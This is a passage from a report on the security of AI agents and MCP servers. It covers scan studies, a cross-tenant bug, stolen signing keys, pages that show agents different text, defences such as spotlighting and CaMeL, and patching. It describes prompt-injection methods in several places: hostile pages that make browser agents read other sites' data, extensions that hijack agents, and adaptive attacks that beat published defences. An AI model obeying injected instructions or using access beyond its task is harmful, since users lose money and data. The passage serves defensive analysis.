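| Padilla | Running servers on the internet | 414 | 47 servers (11.4%) | 68 reportable vulnerabilities |

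Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counted. Kraishan's scanner searched for recognisable hidden instructions in the text of tool definitions, and could have missed disguised ones. Padilla also counted servers that accepted an outsider's fake tool or changed their tools during a session without announcing it. Some of those servers may be badly built rather than malicious.

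Automated scanners also raise many false alarms. Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand and judged only 56% to be real, including only 17% of the command injection findings. Correcting for this lowered the original 11.1% to the 7.6% in the table. Most of that 7.6% came from servers that anyone on the network could reach without logging in, so careless default settings were a bigger problem than clever attacks.

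Padilla's best-known figure, that 91.8% of the 414 servers didn't use OAuth, the standard way to grant an application limited access to an account, also needs care. Padilla excluded servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error, which removed many of the better-protected ones, and some of the remaining servers used other keys or passwords. In the largest scan, 106 of 464 servers (about 23%) let anyone call their tools without credentials. That might be fine for a public hotel search, but it is riskier for the 687 tools Padilla found that could run commands on the server's own machine without access controls.

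Official vulnerability records contain fewer cases. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 records and confirmed 24 as MCP flaws, most of them rated critical or high. The flaws affected servers, the applications that connect to them, and the shared code that developers use to build both.

### Permissions, hosts and stolen keys

An agent with more access than it needs can cause harm even without an attacker. InfoQ points out that a browser agent can expose gaps in permissions that went unnoticed because people used their judgment. A hotel employee who can open the refunds page may know not to use it without a manager's approval, but an agent using the employee's account may have access to the refund tool without being given that rule.

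One such mistake by a server operator can affect many customers at once. In June 2025, the work-management company Asana discovered that a bug in its MCP server could show one organisation's data to users at another. The bug affected about 1,000 customers, and Asana took the server offline for nearly two weeks. Customers could have disconnected from the server, but only Asana could find and fix the fault.

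Directories can fail on an even larger scale if they also run the servers they list. In 2025 the security company GitGuardian found a flaw in Smithery, which lists and hosts MCP servers. The flaw exposed a credential that controlled more than 3,000 hosted applications, and an attacker could have used it to collect the keys that users sent through them. Smithery fixed the flaw within days, and GitGuardian saw no sign that anyone had exploited it.

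Signed requests give attackers another secret to steal, the agent vendor's private key, which the vendor can't revoke immediately. A stolen key that signs logins can do much more damage. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read email at 22 organisations. The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion first, but only Microsoft could revoke the key.

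### Pages that only agents see

A site that recognises an agent can show it something different from what a person would see. In October 2025, the security firm SPLX demonstrated this with test pages that identified AI services by the names in their requests and served them different text. A hotel could show agents a claim that a room is refundable and put the real conditions on the page for people, or it could charge more to people who book through agents.

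The traveller who opens the page to check would see nothing wrong, because the site would serve them the human version. The agent vendor could catch the trick by fetching the page again without identifying itself and comparing the two versions. But honest vendors have promised not to disguise their agents, and the signatures that let a site recognise and admit those agents also let it single them out. Independent testers who are allowed to visit without a signature, like the Consumer Reports bot in the IETF's discussion, would therefore be useful for security as well as consumer protection.

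Some differences are legitimate, such as shorter text and fewer pictures, so anyone making the comparison has to ignore the layout and look for conflicting prices and terms.

### Defences and what they cost

Since 1995, browsers have used the same-origin policy to stop a page from reading another site's data. An agent that can read every open tab can undo that protection. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven agentic browsers in early 2026, and in four of them a hostile page could make the agent read another site's data, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). The results for the other three suggest that browser design affects this risk.

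A browser can restore some of the separation by letting an agent visit only the sites a task requires, as Chrome for Developers recommends. This works well for booking a room at a known hotel. But to compare thirty hotels, the agent needs to visit thirty sites, and either the traveller has to approve them or the software has to guess which ones the task requires.

The most familiar defence is to ask the user to approve important actions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends mandatory human approval for payments, use of credentials, data exports, changes to access and destructive operations. But people get used to approving. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, and people form the habit by approving harmless requests.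 An approval request also doesn't protect the user if it repeats a false description of what the tool will do.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires, so that a successful attack achieves less. It can also reduce interruptions. When Anthropic confined Claude Code to particular folders and network addresses, permission requests fell by 84% in the company's internal use. A hotel could apply the same principle by issuing a token that lets an agent book rooms up to €300 but not change the account's email address. The drawback is that a task may grow beyond the agent's access. For example, an agent without permission to cancel bookings can't help when the traveller's plans change.

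Developers also try to separate the user's instructions from untrusted data. Spotlighting, a simple version of this, marks or encodes outside text and tells the model to treat it as information. Encoding the text uses about 33% more tokens, and the model can still follow instructions in it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, as real attackers would. They got past 12 published defences, including spotlighting, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

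Stronger versions don't rely on the model to notice an attack. In CaMeL, which researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, one model writes a plan using only the user's request. Another model reads the untrusted pages but can't call any tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from. A hostile hotel review could still mislead the agent about the breakfast, but it couldn't add a payment to the plan. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES, which also tracks the flow of information and uses fixed rules to block attacks.

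The loss of seven percentage points is acceptable in a payment agent. It is harder to accept in a general assistant, because people often want an agent to follow instructions it finds, such as the hotel's directions for changing a booking. Vendors can offer both a strict and a less strict version, but then somebody has to decide which tasks get the strict one.

Directory review catches some dangerous tools before users encounter them. OpenAI, for example, locks the names and descriptions of a published app's tools until the developer submits a new version. This stops developers from silently changing the descriptions, but they can still change the code on their own servers. Browser extension stores have had a related problem. In December 2025, Koi described a group that had run extensions with 4.3 million installations. Some of the extensions behaved well for years before an update made them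 malicious, and Google had given one of them its "Featured" badge.

In September 2026, Ofonagoro reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that malicious browser extensions could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. A store's review of extensions therefore affects the safety of another company's agent.

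### Who can patch, and how far a failure spreads

A large vendor can respond to a new attack faster than thousands of hotels can. According to ITPro, OpenAI had an internal team attack Atlas, trained a new model against the attacks the team found, and set up a "rapid response loop" for later flaws. Every user gets such an update without doing anything. The vendor also sees attacks across millions of tasks and can use them to improve its filters, as large email providers can with spam.

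Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 63 times as often without safeguards as with them. Developers who build independent agents on the same model have to supply equivalent safeguards or accept the higher risk. This may give users who care about security a good reason to choose the vendor's own agent. Making the model itself more resistant to attacks would narrow the gap, because independent developers would benefit too.

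But a company that can patch quickly may not do so. Most of the vendors in the LayerX tests hadn't fixed the flaw when it became public. A failure in a central product also affects everyone who uses it, and some of these products share underlying code. Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon all use Chromium, and all four appear in the report on malicious extensions.

An attack through an independent server reaches fewer people than one through a major browser, but many of these servers have nobody maintaining them. The malicious email package reached hundreds of organisations, whereas a major browser has hundreds of millions of users. Kraishan found 2,548 registry entries whose code repositories no longer exist. Among servers that still listed an outdated MCP connection method, 44.2% had a high-severity finding, compared with 12.3% of those using the current one. These are raw scanner results,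 so the true rates are lower, but the difference is large. Padilla found that 193 of 464 live servers were gone three days later, which removed their flaws but also the services their users relied on.

Suppose a browser agent with 100 million users has a flaw that the vendor fixes in one day, while a server with 1,000 users has a flaw that lasts a year. The browser flaw creates 100 million user-days of exposure, and the server flaw creates 365,000. It would take about 274 such servers to match the browser, which is plausible in a registry of more than 21,000. The browser flaw is still worse in one respect, because a single attacker could use it against everyone on the same day.

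Independent servers also share code. In July 2025 the security company JFrog reported a critical flaw in mcp-remote, a small program that connects local applications to remote MCP servers. The program had been downloaded more than 437,000 times, and each user had to update their own copy.

Several useful defences don't need a powerful gatekeeper. Kraishan recommends that the registry store each version of a server's tool definitions and treat a change of host as a new release that users must approve. Until the registry does this, an agent's software can remember the host and a fingerprint of the code from the first connection, and warn the user if either changes. An open-source agent can do this as well as ChatGPT. But users would see more warnings, mostly about harmless updates, and may learn to dismiss them. Popularity is a poor substitute for these checks, because the number of stars a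 server had on GitHub, the code-hosting site, was almost unrelated to the number of flaws Kraishan found.

Removing a malicious server everywhere requires central power, such as that held by a company whose directory most agents use. That power is valuable in an emergency, but the company could also use it to remove a competitor's harmless server. If the only explanation it gives is "security", outsiders can't tell whether the server was malicious. The company could reduce the risk of abuse by giving the affected developer the evidence immediately, publishing it once users are safe, and letting someone outside the company hear an appeal.
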